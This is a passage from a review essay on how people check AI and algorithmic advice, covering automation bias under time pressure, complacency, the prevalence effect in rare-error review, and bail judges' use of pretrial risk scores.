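That result did not hold up in a larger, redesigned version of the study with 302 people. Participants gave an answer, saw advice that was wrong half the time, and then gave a final answer. They earned 50 cents for each correct decision. In one condition they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one, and in another they had to be right within 30 seconds to earn anything. The penalty had mixed effects. In two of the three groups, people who had been right at first gave in to wrong advice somewhat more often.

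The 30-second limit did more damage, mainly in the group that saw explanations written by ChatGPT. People in that group who were initially wrong switched to correct advice less often, and those who were initially right abandoned their answers for wrong advice more often. They had become worse at telling good advice from bad, not simply more deferential, even though participants used only about 20 of their 30 seconds on average. ChatGPT could produce an explanation for either answer, so a hurried reader had little basis for judging the advice.

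Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found that taking longer does not guarantee better checking. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented disease in pictures of block creatures, with help from an AI that was right on 28 of 40 cases. Some believed the disease was life-threatening and that they could lose a £4.50 bonus; the others believed it was mild and that they could lose £1.50. Nobody had a time limit. The high-stakes group spent longer on each case but made more mistakes on the cases the AI got wrong.

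In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer when given wrong advice. Johnson interprets the high-stakes results as a reversal, in which people who took longer deferred more. But multiplying the estimates gives almost no relationship between time and deference in that group. This finding is weaker than a reversal, but still discouraging for anyone who hopes that serious consequences and a minimum reading time will be enough to prevent deference to wrong advice.

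### Why hurry would change reliance

The simplest explanation is that hurried people gather less evidence. They read fewer rules or look at fewer cells, so they are less able to tell good advice from bad and should reject more good advice and accept more bad advice. The hotel-review participants who saw ChatGPT's explanations fit this pattern.

Another possibility is that people need less evidence to accept advice, so they would follow more of it, right or wrong. Van Rossum fitted a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up from a starting point until it reaches one of two boundaries. If the starting point is closer to the boundary for agreeing, less evidence is needed to agree. Advice influenced decisions mainly by moving the starting point, and time pressure strengthened the lean towards agreement.

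Deferring more can also be the right response if time pressure lowers the person's accuracy more than the AI's. *The PERFORM Study* (Martinelli, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how large that difference could be. Twenty-four residents in obstetrics and gynaecology at one Italian university and eight language models separately answered the same 60 multiple-choice questions, 20 of them under a time limit. The residents answered 73.2% of the untimed questions and 49.6% of the timed ones correctly, compared with 76.9% and 67.5% for the models. Copying an average model's answers would therefore have raised an average resident's score by about 4 percentage points on the untimed questions and 18 on the timed ones.

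This is more an illustration than a test, because no resident saw a model's answer. The models also scored lower on the timed questions, and since a time limit doesn't make a language model rush, those questions were probably harder. Martinelli and colleagues adjust for this by multiplying the residents' timed score by 1.139, the ratio of the models' untimed score to their timed score. The adjusted score is 56.5%, still about 17 points below the residents' untimed score. The sample is small, and the models, all tested in 2024, ranged from 58% to 90% correct, so the gain from copying would depend heavily on which model a resident consulted. The paper's overall score of 65% for residents also doesn't match its scores for the five training years, which average about 55%.

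For numerical estimates, a standard formula gives the best weight to put on advice. If the person's errors and the AI's are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, it is

w = σ_h² / (σ_h² + σ_a²)

where σ_h and σ_a are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the person's errors and the AI's. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the countdown increased the experts' unaided errors by about 13%, which increases σ_h² by about 27%. If 0.48 was the right weight to give the AI without the countdown, the right weight with it is 0.54, and that is the rise Rosbach and colleagues recorded. The exact match is partly luck, given how noisy their measure is. Still, a shift of this size could be sensible weighting and not bias.

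Older research on automated aids partly supports this explanation. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Rice and Keller found in 2009 that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they complied with it and did at least as well as the aid. The paper, a follow-up to that study, suggests that time pressure helps in this way only when the target is hard to find.

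In some studies, however, people under time pressure don't seem to have weighed the AI's advice sensibly. Van Rossum's hurried participants did not rely more on the better AI, where extra reliance would have helped most. Swaroop and colleagues' hurried over-reliers scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first, but would have averaged about 70% if they had copied the AI every time. They followed its bad advice without fully benefiting from its good advice.

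### Does workload reliably worsen automation bias?

Researchers often write as if the effect were settled. Padmakumar and colleagues cite "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance on external tools, but their references include Swaroop, Haduong and Rosbach, whose results are much less uniform. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, a proposal for managing cyber alerts on submarines, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) write that complacency intensifies under load, citing older work on trust in automation. They describe their central claim, that conditions on board predict worse human review, as a hypothesis still to be tested.

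In healthcare, the claim that time pressure increases deference usually rests on two reviews, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's *Automation Bias* (2012) and a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera. As Rosbach and colleagues summarise them, Goddard and colleagues reported that clinicians gave up right answers for wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases, and Lyell and Coiera found that faulty software raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. These are the reviews' best-known figures, but they measure the effect of wrong advice and don't compare busy clinicians with unhurried ones.

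Rosbach and colleagues name five studies in the 2012 review that measured such reversals, including a test by Friedman and colleagues of two diagnostic programs and research by Bogun and colleagues on misdiagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. None of the five examined how circumstances such as time pressure changed the result. Goddard and colleagues list cognitive load among the possible influences, along with inexperience, trust and interface design. Rosbach and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive on whether these factors have a consistent effect, and they cite conflicting experiments on time pressure. Rice and colleagues found more dependence on automation under time pressure, while Rieger and Manzey found less.

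Human-factors research links automation bias to multitasking, but watching several displays at once is a different kind of pressure from that on a pathologist who has ten seconds to assess one image. Automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, possibly because the machine's output is hard to verify. Rosbach and colleagues point out that in an ordinary laboratory the pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting, and pathologists have no countdown for each one.

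## Why reviewers miss the errors of a usually reliable system

Reviewers who have enough time for each case may still miss errors if the system is nearly always right. A reviewer who checks 200 recommendations sees about 20 errors if the error rate is 10%, but only about one if it is 0.5%, and so may work for days without seeing any. Reviewers also have other tasks that need their attention, and people who rarely see a fault tend to want stronger evidence before they report one.

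### What a check is worth

Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer gives a simple way to work out when checking saves time. In the prompt, each look at a line of the source document took three minutes, and a missed error led to ten hours of later work. Nine looks covered every line, so a full check took 27 minutes and saved time on average only if the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. At an error rate of 10%, a full check avoids an average of 60 minutes of later work. At 0.5% it avoids three minutes, so skipping it is sensible with those times, though a quicker partial check may still be worthwhile.

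Under a heavy caseload, a recommendation must be more likely to be wrong before a full check is worthwhile, because each minute spent on one case delays the others. If a long queue makes a reviewer's minute twice as valuable, a full check is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 9%.

The table shows what a reviewer with six hours a day would find according to Lijo's search curve, again assuming that finding an error takes five minutes on average.

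| Error rate | Cases a day | Minutes per case | Errors caught a day | Errors missed a day | Checks per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 14 |
| 0.5% | 60 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 286 |
| 0.5% | 360 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1,100 |

With the better system and the same caseload, the reviewer catches one error about every five days, so a manager might reasonably conclude that the reviewer could handle more cases. At six times the caseload, the reviewer misses almost as many errors a day as with the worse system, although the share of cases with a missed error is still much lower (0.4% instead of 3%).

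The curve assumes that reviewers try equally hard however few errors there are to find, which is doubtful. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay required to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. The pay rises because each error takes more checks to find. By a rough calculation, if a firm pays only for errors caught, and a check always finds the error, each payment has to cover the effort of ten checks at a 10% error rate and 200 at 0.5%.

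Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, modelled the same tension between an AI's quality and its user's effort, and ran an experiment with recruiters. According to Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with an AI that was right 75% of the time stayed more critical. Collins also asks whether inattentive recruiters might get better results, which is quite possible if the AI is more accurate than they are, as the algorithm was in the joke experiment.

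### When other tasks compete for attention

Psychologists call reduced monitoring of a trusted machine *complacency*, and the early evidence comes from aviation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people use a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions but missed some. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

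After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was their only task, people caught these failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research that followed. They concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, and argued that both problems depend largely on attention.

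These conclusions concern older automation. If they also apply to reading case files, a heavy caseload could weaken checking even without a time limit on any single case, because a doctor who reviews recommendations also has patients to see. Someone who only reviews might stay more alert, at least for half an hour.

The finding about instructions may be too pessimistic. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93% of participants who were warned said afterwards that they had noticed AI errors, compared with 82% of those who were not. The paper also concludes that warnings made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias.

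### The prevalence effect

People searching for a target miss it more often when it is rare. This is the *prevalence effect*, and it worries radiologists because screening finds only three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

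*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that no target was present, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. Time limits on each search made no significant difference either, though tasks with short limits often involve simpler images.

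If a wrong recommendation is like a rare target, reviewers of a reliable system will have a higher criterion, c, and about the same sensitivity, d′. A good reviewer should make some of that shift, because the best criterion rises as errors become rarer. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the best criterion for the sharp reviewer described earlier is ln(9)/2.87, or 0.77, at an error rate of 10%, and she catches 75% of errors. At an error rate of 0.5%, it is ln(199)/2.87, or 1.84, and she catches 34%. If she kept her criterion at 0.77 when the error rate was 0.5%, she would catch two more errors in every 1,000 cases and make about 13 more needless overrides.

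A low detection rate for rare errors is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are careless. But it does harm where missing an error is far worse than overriding a correct recommendation, as with cancer.

The laboratory results may exaggerate what happens at work. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in studies where people learned after every search whether they had been right, and few workplaces can provide that feedback. In some classification tasks without it, people shifted in the opposite direction, widening a category to include milder examples as clear ones became scarce. A reviewer who rarely sees a serious error might similarly start to flag trivial ones. Effects also tended to be larger in smaller studies, a possible sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

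Giving people more time may not be enough to fix the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve the detection of rare targets. Neither slowing people down nor adding a second searcher helped. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, but they also raised false alarms. This result is part of the case for planting test cases among real ones. The evidence on slowing people down is mixed, since Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment by Rich and colleagues in which forced delays did reduce the shift.

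### A heart-sound system that stops working

In a randomised study, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues directly tested what reviewers do when a trusted AI breaks down. Their paper, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. More than a third of the participants were final-year medical students, and the rest were physicians.

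The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the screen also showed graphs from a different recording than the one participants heard, another sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so every correct answer there was an override. Participants therefore caught 58% of the AI's errors, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) volunteered that the system had become less reliable, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

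In the first block, participants scored below the 90% they would have reached by copying the AI, so they must have rejected some correct advice. In the later blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people were unaided. Unaided accuracy was measured from the half of participants who had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer. Their first answers did not become significantly less accurate over the session, so the recordings had not simply become harder. These participants often abandoned a correct first answer after seeing the AI's.

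Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not protect people from bad advice, although Schlicker and colleagues expected it to. In the last block, the judge-first group was right 52% of the time, and the group that saw the AI's answer first was right 65% of the time. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the gap has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so this is poor evidence that judging first does harm, but there is no sign of a benefit either.

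In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, people who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice followed poor advice less often, especially under time pressure. The heart-sound results may differ because the puzzles came with a page of explicit rules that let people verify their answers, while heart sounds are harder to be sure about. As the AI became less reliable, participants in the heart-sound study lost confidence in their own first answers, even though those answers were no worse, and this happened before they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's reported accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

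The study has several limits. The AI deteriorated quickly and always in the same order, whereas a real fault might be subtle or come and go. Accuracy in the last block is hard to interpret because either the mismatched graphs or the wrong advice could have lowered it. Participants worked in a laboratory on a single task, with no patient to examine and no time pressure. Schlicker and colleagues, who list these limits themselves, expect that competing tasks and time pressure would make oversight even harder.

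The study is also better evidence about an AI's reputation than about long experience with it, because participants saw only ten recordings before the decline began. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, as described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, has the same problem. They showed 27 radiologists ten correct AI suggestions on mammograms before the wrong ones began. Even very experienced radiologists were right far less often when the suggestion was wrong, but all of them saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed.

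### Effort, pay and attitudes

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied people's first experiences with an AI, the effort required to correct it, and the reward for accuracy. They had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. The researchers had actually chosen the figures, so they knew which were wrong. Each worker saw ten tables and marked the figure for each as correct or incorrect. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

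Some workers had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but they also made fewer needless corrections. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for workers who only had to mark the figure, but this difference disappeared in an analysis that controlled for age, attitudes and other characteristics. The typing requirement seems to have made workers more reluctant to mark figures as wrong, without changing how well they could tell right figures from wrong ones.

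People disagreed less when disagreeing took more work, which is direct evidence of a tendency to accept the default response. It is still unclear whether this tendency gets stronger under a heavy caseload, because every worker had the same ten tables. Beck and colleagues think a longer task might have shown more effect from fatigue.

A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of workers made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or workers may already have been doing their best. Knowledge seemed to matter a great deal. Workers caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 seconds on right ones.

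It also made no difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. This is evidence against a strong effect of first impressions, but three cases are very few, and nobody told the workers which figures had been wrong. People may need to learn of a failure before they become more careful, as some users of AI agents in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reported doing. The experiment also can't show how people check a system that rarely fails, because four of the last seven figures were wrong.

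Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also made more needless corrections. Beck and colleagues had measured these attitudes a week earlier, but for only 1,230 of the workers. Sceptics may also differ from other workers in other ways, so hiring them as reviewers might not produce the same result.

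### Teachers and the label "AI"

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) found in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* that people sometimes treat a machine's error differently from a colleague's even when they review only one case. Long runs of right answers and competing tasks therefore can't be the whole explanation. In this preregistered experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus*, 1,339 Greek teachers each reviewed one piece of student work with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A random half learned that the grade came from a colleague, and the rest that it came from an AI.

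The suggested grade was always wrong. Some teachers graded work that deserved an 8, so the suggestion was too harsh, and others graded work that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. They could easily work out the fair grade from a checklist showing which of the five answers were correct.

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' final grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.6 points if it came from the AI. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.50. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label had no significant effect, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of 0.30 points. However, a test that combined all the teachers found that the label's effect differed significantly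 between harsh and lenient suggestions.

Teachers therefore deferred to the AI selectively. An overall error detection rate could hide this. Suppose reviewers of welfare claims catch 40% of an AI's wrong refusals and 60% of its wrong approvals. If the two errors are equally common, the reviewers catch 50% overall, the same as reviewers who catch half of each, but more eligible people go without money. The agency would notice this only if it measured each kind of error separately.

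It is less clear why teachers were more willing to accept harsh grades from an AI. Goulas and colleagues argue that a strict grade makes an AI seem competent, and that teachers' views of its ability and responsibility explain over half of the effect. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their grades, so the ratings may partly reflect the choice. Goulas and colleagues describe this part of the evidence as suggestive.

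Teachers generally had a low opinion of AI grading. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. Beck and colleagues found that sceptics caught more errors, but they compared people with different attitudes, while Goulas and colleagues compared how similar groups of teachers responded to different labels. Both findings could be true, since sceptics could be better reviewers than enthusiasts even if both groups give a machine's harsh judgement too much weight.

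The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain. Each teacher saw only one exercise, so the experiment can't show whether deference would have grown or faded over many exercises. Goulas and colleagues expect that time pressure and fatigue could push teachers towards either the AI's grade or their own judgement.

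## Bail and sentencing judges with risk scores

Bail courts are a good place to study deference to algorithms outside the laboratory. Judges decide many similar cases in a day, often within minutes, and in many American courts they see an algorithm's recommendation before they rule. A mistake can jail someone who hasn't been convicted, or free someone who goes on to hurt people. Judges often disagree with these recommendations, and in one set of courts they disagreed more often than they agreed. The evidence is much less clear on whether their disagreements improve decisions or change under a heavy caseload.

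### How a score becomes a recommendation

After an arrest, a judge may release the defendant until trial on a promise to return to court, add conditions such as regular check-ins, require bail money, or keep the defendant in jail. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely the defendant is, if released, to miss a court date or be arrested again.

Most scores come from simple arithmetic. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions use. It adds up points for the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. This produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violent crime. Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning these into a recommendation, so the same defendant could get a recommendation of release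 in one county and cash bail in another.

The predictions are only moderately good. A common measure is how often a tool gives a higher score to a defendant who goes on to offend than to one who doesn't. Guessing would achieve 50%. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, cites an analysis of six pretrial tools that found rates of 64% to 73%. A judge who knows something relevant about the defendant therefore has plenty of room to improve on the score.

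*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's own algorithm recommended detention for defendants with the highest score for new crime, about 16% of cases. It recommended release for everyone else, usually with check-ins by phone or in person.

Judges received a report with the scores, the recommendation and every factor behind them. It also contained information that the algorithm did not use, such as a full description of the charges and notes from a pretrial services officer. In one example, the algorithm recommended release with in-person check-ins. The report also showed that the defendant was homeless, faced a charge of endangering children and was already on release for similar charges. The officer urged the judge to override the recommendation.

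Judges generally used this report to reach a decision before the hearing began. The defendant then appeared by video from jail, and the judge typically asked no questions. The prosecutor was almost never there, and public defenders gave only perfunctory information. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. Any real checking happened while the judge read the report, so the length of the hearing is poor evidence of how carefully the judge checked.

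### How often judges disagree with the recommendation

The judges in this city overrode 18% of recommendations. They overrode about 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. The recommendations still influenced them, as shown by a drop of nearly 14 percentage points in the release rate at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detain.

Judges might have made many of the same decisions without the algorithm, so the share of recommendations they accept overstates its influence. Two randomised trials of the PSA give a better idea. In each, researchers showed judges the PSA in about half of cases, chosen at random or nearly so. The researchers also had recommendations for the rest, so they could compare these with the decisions judges made without seeing them.

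*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. An earlier paper on the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), reports that in every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest.

Imai and colleagues report the other trial, which covered 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first bail decision online from a file, without a hearing. The file held the charges and a one- or two-paragraph account by an officer, and judges could search for the defendant's criminal record.

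The table shows how often judges departed from the recommendations. The percentages for Dane County come from the counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint, and those for Utah come from the shares that Imai and colleagues report. Where judges did not see the recommendation, an "override" is a decision that differed from it.

| Court | Recommendation visible? | Overrides of release recommendations | Overrides of cash bail or detention recommendations | Overrides of all recommendations |
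|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city | Yes | 12% | 54% | 18% |
| Dane County | No | 15% | 57% | 30% |
| Dane County | Yes | 11% | 48% | 24% |
| Utah | No | 80% | 15% | 58% |
| Utah | Yes | 72% | 16% | 52% |

Judges in Dane County agreed with about 76% of the recommendations they saw and would have agreed with about 70% without seeing them, a difference of 5.6 percentage points with a margin of error of about four points either way. In Utah, seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about six points, from 42% to 48%. The Utah judges overrode recommendations more than twice as often as the Dane County judges, but seeing the recommendations had about the same effect on agreement in both places.

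In all three places, judges were much more likely to override a recommendation that went against their usual decision than one that matched it. Dane County judges released about three-quarters of defendants without cash bail, and most of their overrides rejected a recommendation of cash bail. Utah judges set cash bail in 82% of cases when they had no PSA, and they rejected most recommendations to release. A judge short of time might therefore default to the court's usual decision rather than the machine's recommendation. In that case, a heavier caseload could raise the override rate in Utah and lower it in the mid-Atlantic city, where most recommendations match the usual decision.

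The same pattern would appear if judges had thought carefully about every case but were stricter or more lenient than the people who designed the recommendations. To tell whether judges' overrides are good, researchers have to separate a judge's strictness from their skill.

### Scoring overrides at equal release rates

A judge who jails more defendants will usually see fewer missed court dates and rearrests, even if the judge is bad at choosing whom to jail. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would make at the same release rate.

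Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss court or face a new arrest. That is a misconduct rate of 20%. Now rank the same 100 defendants by risk score and release the 80 with the lowest scores. If 14 of them would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate is 17.5%. In general, the effect of the judge's discretion is

Δ = M_judge − M_algorithm

where both misconduct rates are for the same number of releases. Here Δ is 2.5 percentage points, so the judge's choices made the outcome worse. A judge who followed the algorithm's ranking but drew the line at a different score would have a Δ of zero, however many recommendations they overrode.

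The algorithm would release some people whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done if free. Angelova and colleagues estimated this by comparing judges. The court's rota assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so judges on similar shifts faced similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80% see a misconduct rate of 12%, and judges who release 90% see 13%. Extending that trend to 100% suggests a rate of 14% if the court released all of them. They repeated the calculation at many cut-off scores to match each judge's release rate.

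On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Roughly 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges chose their overrides no better than chance. Angelova and colleagues give the same 90% and 10% in the abstract of the later journal version.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so override rates could not identify them. The difference seems to be how judges used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the better judges put more weight than the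 weaker judges on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, and less on demographic factors such as race.

Some of these findings depend on the method's assumption that only misconduct matters, which is close to the law in this city but may not match what every judge cares about. A judge who released a riskier defendant because the defendant would lose their children if jailed would look unskilled. Angelova and colleagues found similar results across different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants, so special sympathy for one group is an unlikely explanation. The estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, so a court couldn't use them to give only those judges the power to override.

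If a heavy caseload had made the judges defer to the risk scores more often, misconduct might have fallen overall, just as following the superior algorithm improved choices in the joke experiment. But the skill of the best 10% of judges would have been wasted. Those judges had the same reports and the same brief hearings as their colleagues, so lack of time can't be the only reason most overrides were poor.

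### When decisions change but outcomes don't

The Dane County trial tested whether seeing the recommendation made judges more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at two kinds of mistake: releasing someone without cash bail who was then arrested for a new crime, and setting cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested for one if released without it. Researchers can't observe the second mistake directly, but random assignment lets them measure how its frequency changes.

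Suppose that 75 of every 100 defendants would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail. Judges without the PSA release 60 of those 75, and judges with it release 62. Researchers can count the 60 and the 62 because they know what released people did. They can't count the 75, but random assignment makes that number about the same in both groups. So if judges with the PSA release two more of these defendants, they must also set cash bail needlessly for two fewer.

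In the real data, seeing the PSA made no significant difference to either kind of mistake or to the total. It also barely changed how often judges set cash bail, which was about 25% of cases without the PSA and 26% with it. Judges moved cash bail from some defendants to others, but this did not make their decisions measurably more accurate. These were interim data from around 40% of the cases in the trial.

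*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report, which found much the same. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, judges released 45% without cash bail when they had the PSA and 58% when they didn't. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But the share of all defendants arrested for a new crime did not differ significantly (28% with the PSA and 27% without), nor did missed court dates, violent crime or days in jail.

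Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons for the lack of improvement. The PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, and bail itself may have had little effect on behaviour. By their estimate, only about 5% of defendants would offend or miss court without cash bail but not with it. If so, even perfect decisions about cash bail could hardly have changed the crime rate, and the lack of improvement would not show that judges were inattentive.

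Imai and colleagues similarly criticize risk scores in general for predicting only what a defendant will do without bail. A judge also needs to know whether bail would change that behavior. Some high-risk defendants would offend with or without bail, and bail could make some people more likely to offend. A judge who overrides a recommendation of cash bail might agree that the defendant is risky but think that bail won't help.

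Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that automatically following the PSA's recommendations would have produced more needless cash bail than the judges did. The recommendations called for cash bail in about 36% of Dane County cases, far more than the judges set, and a harsher policy will produce more needless bail even if it ranks people well. The finding that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their algorithm came from a different comparison. Angelova and colleagues studied another tool and held the release rate equal, so differences in harshness did not affect the result. Together, the two studies suggest that a risk score can rank defendants better than most judges do while its recommendations use a worse cutoff.

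### The cover a recommendation gives

Judges may follow a recommendation because it contains useful information, or because following it protects them if something goes wrong. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in Kentucky to separate these explanations.

Kentucky judges set initial bail by phone. A pretrial officer described the case, and the judge decided within a few minutes. Officers could already tell judges whether an algorithm rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation against money bail for anyone rated low or moderate, without changing how the ratings were calculated. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk."

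The recommendation was far more lenient than existing practice. About 90% of defendants in Albright's data had low or moderate ratings, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. The threshold was a policy choice that the algorithm could not determine. Legislators set it at 14 points on the underlying scale, while a threshold of 4 would have kept leniency at its existing level.

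Albright compared about 131,000 cases before and after the change, using high-risk cases, which got no recommendation, as a comparison group. Decisions not to require money rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of that increase may have come from the ratings, because the law also required judges to consider them. Albright estimates that judges had previously used them in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, she estimates that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

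She also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had none of the algorithm's risk factors. Judges should be able to see without an algorithm that these people are low-risk, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points. This suggests that recommendations do more than give judges new information.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less costly to the judge. In a simplified form of her model, a judge sets money bail when

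P(jail) × C(jail) < P(misconduct) × C(misconduct)

P(jail) is the chance that the defendant stays in jail because of money bail, and C(jail) is the criticism the judge expects if that happens. P(misconduct) is the chance that the defendant reoffends or misses court if released without money bail, and C(misconduct) is the blame the judge expects if that happens.

Suppose money bail would keep a defendant in jail half the time, and the judge counts that detention as a loss of 2. The expected loss from money bail is then 1. If the chance of misconduct is 20% and the blame for it counts as a loss of 10, the expected loss from leniency is 2, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation to release reduces the blame to 4, because the judge can point to the legislature, the expected loss from leniency falls to 0.8. The judge now chooses leniency, although the defendant's risk has not changed.

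This fits the results, but other explanations do too. Judges may have taken the recommendation as what the law called for and tried to comply. Albright cites a theoretical paper by McLaughlin and Spiess in which recommendations change decision-makers' preferences as well as their beliefs. Agreeing was also slightly easier than disagreeing, which required giving a reason. In Beck and colleagues' experiment with company reports, people corrected an AI less often when they had to type in the right value, so even a little extra work could matter. Albright's design is good at showing that the recommendation had an effect of its own, but less good at identifying which of these motives produced it.

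Some separate evidence suggests that judges respond to the threat of blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed very little. A visible mistake is more damaging to a judge before an election, but risk scores are no more accurate then, so the extra agreement looks more like self-protection than better use of evidence.

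However, the desire for protection from blame can't be the main influence on every decision. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode more than half of recommendations to detain, although releasing a defendant against such advice should expose a judge to the most blame. The law there directs judges to release most defendants, and outside election season that duty may outweigh the fear of blame.

Heavy caseloads could make judges value the cover of a recommendation more. A judge with time to study a file can find reasons in it to defend an unusual decision, but a hurried judge may have no such reasons. Albright's study doesn't test this, because all her judges decided within minutes and she did not compare busier courts with quieter ones.

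### Do tired judges take the easy option?

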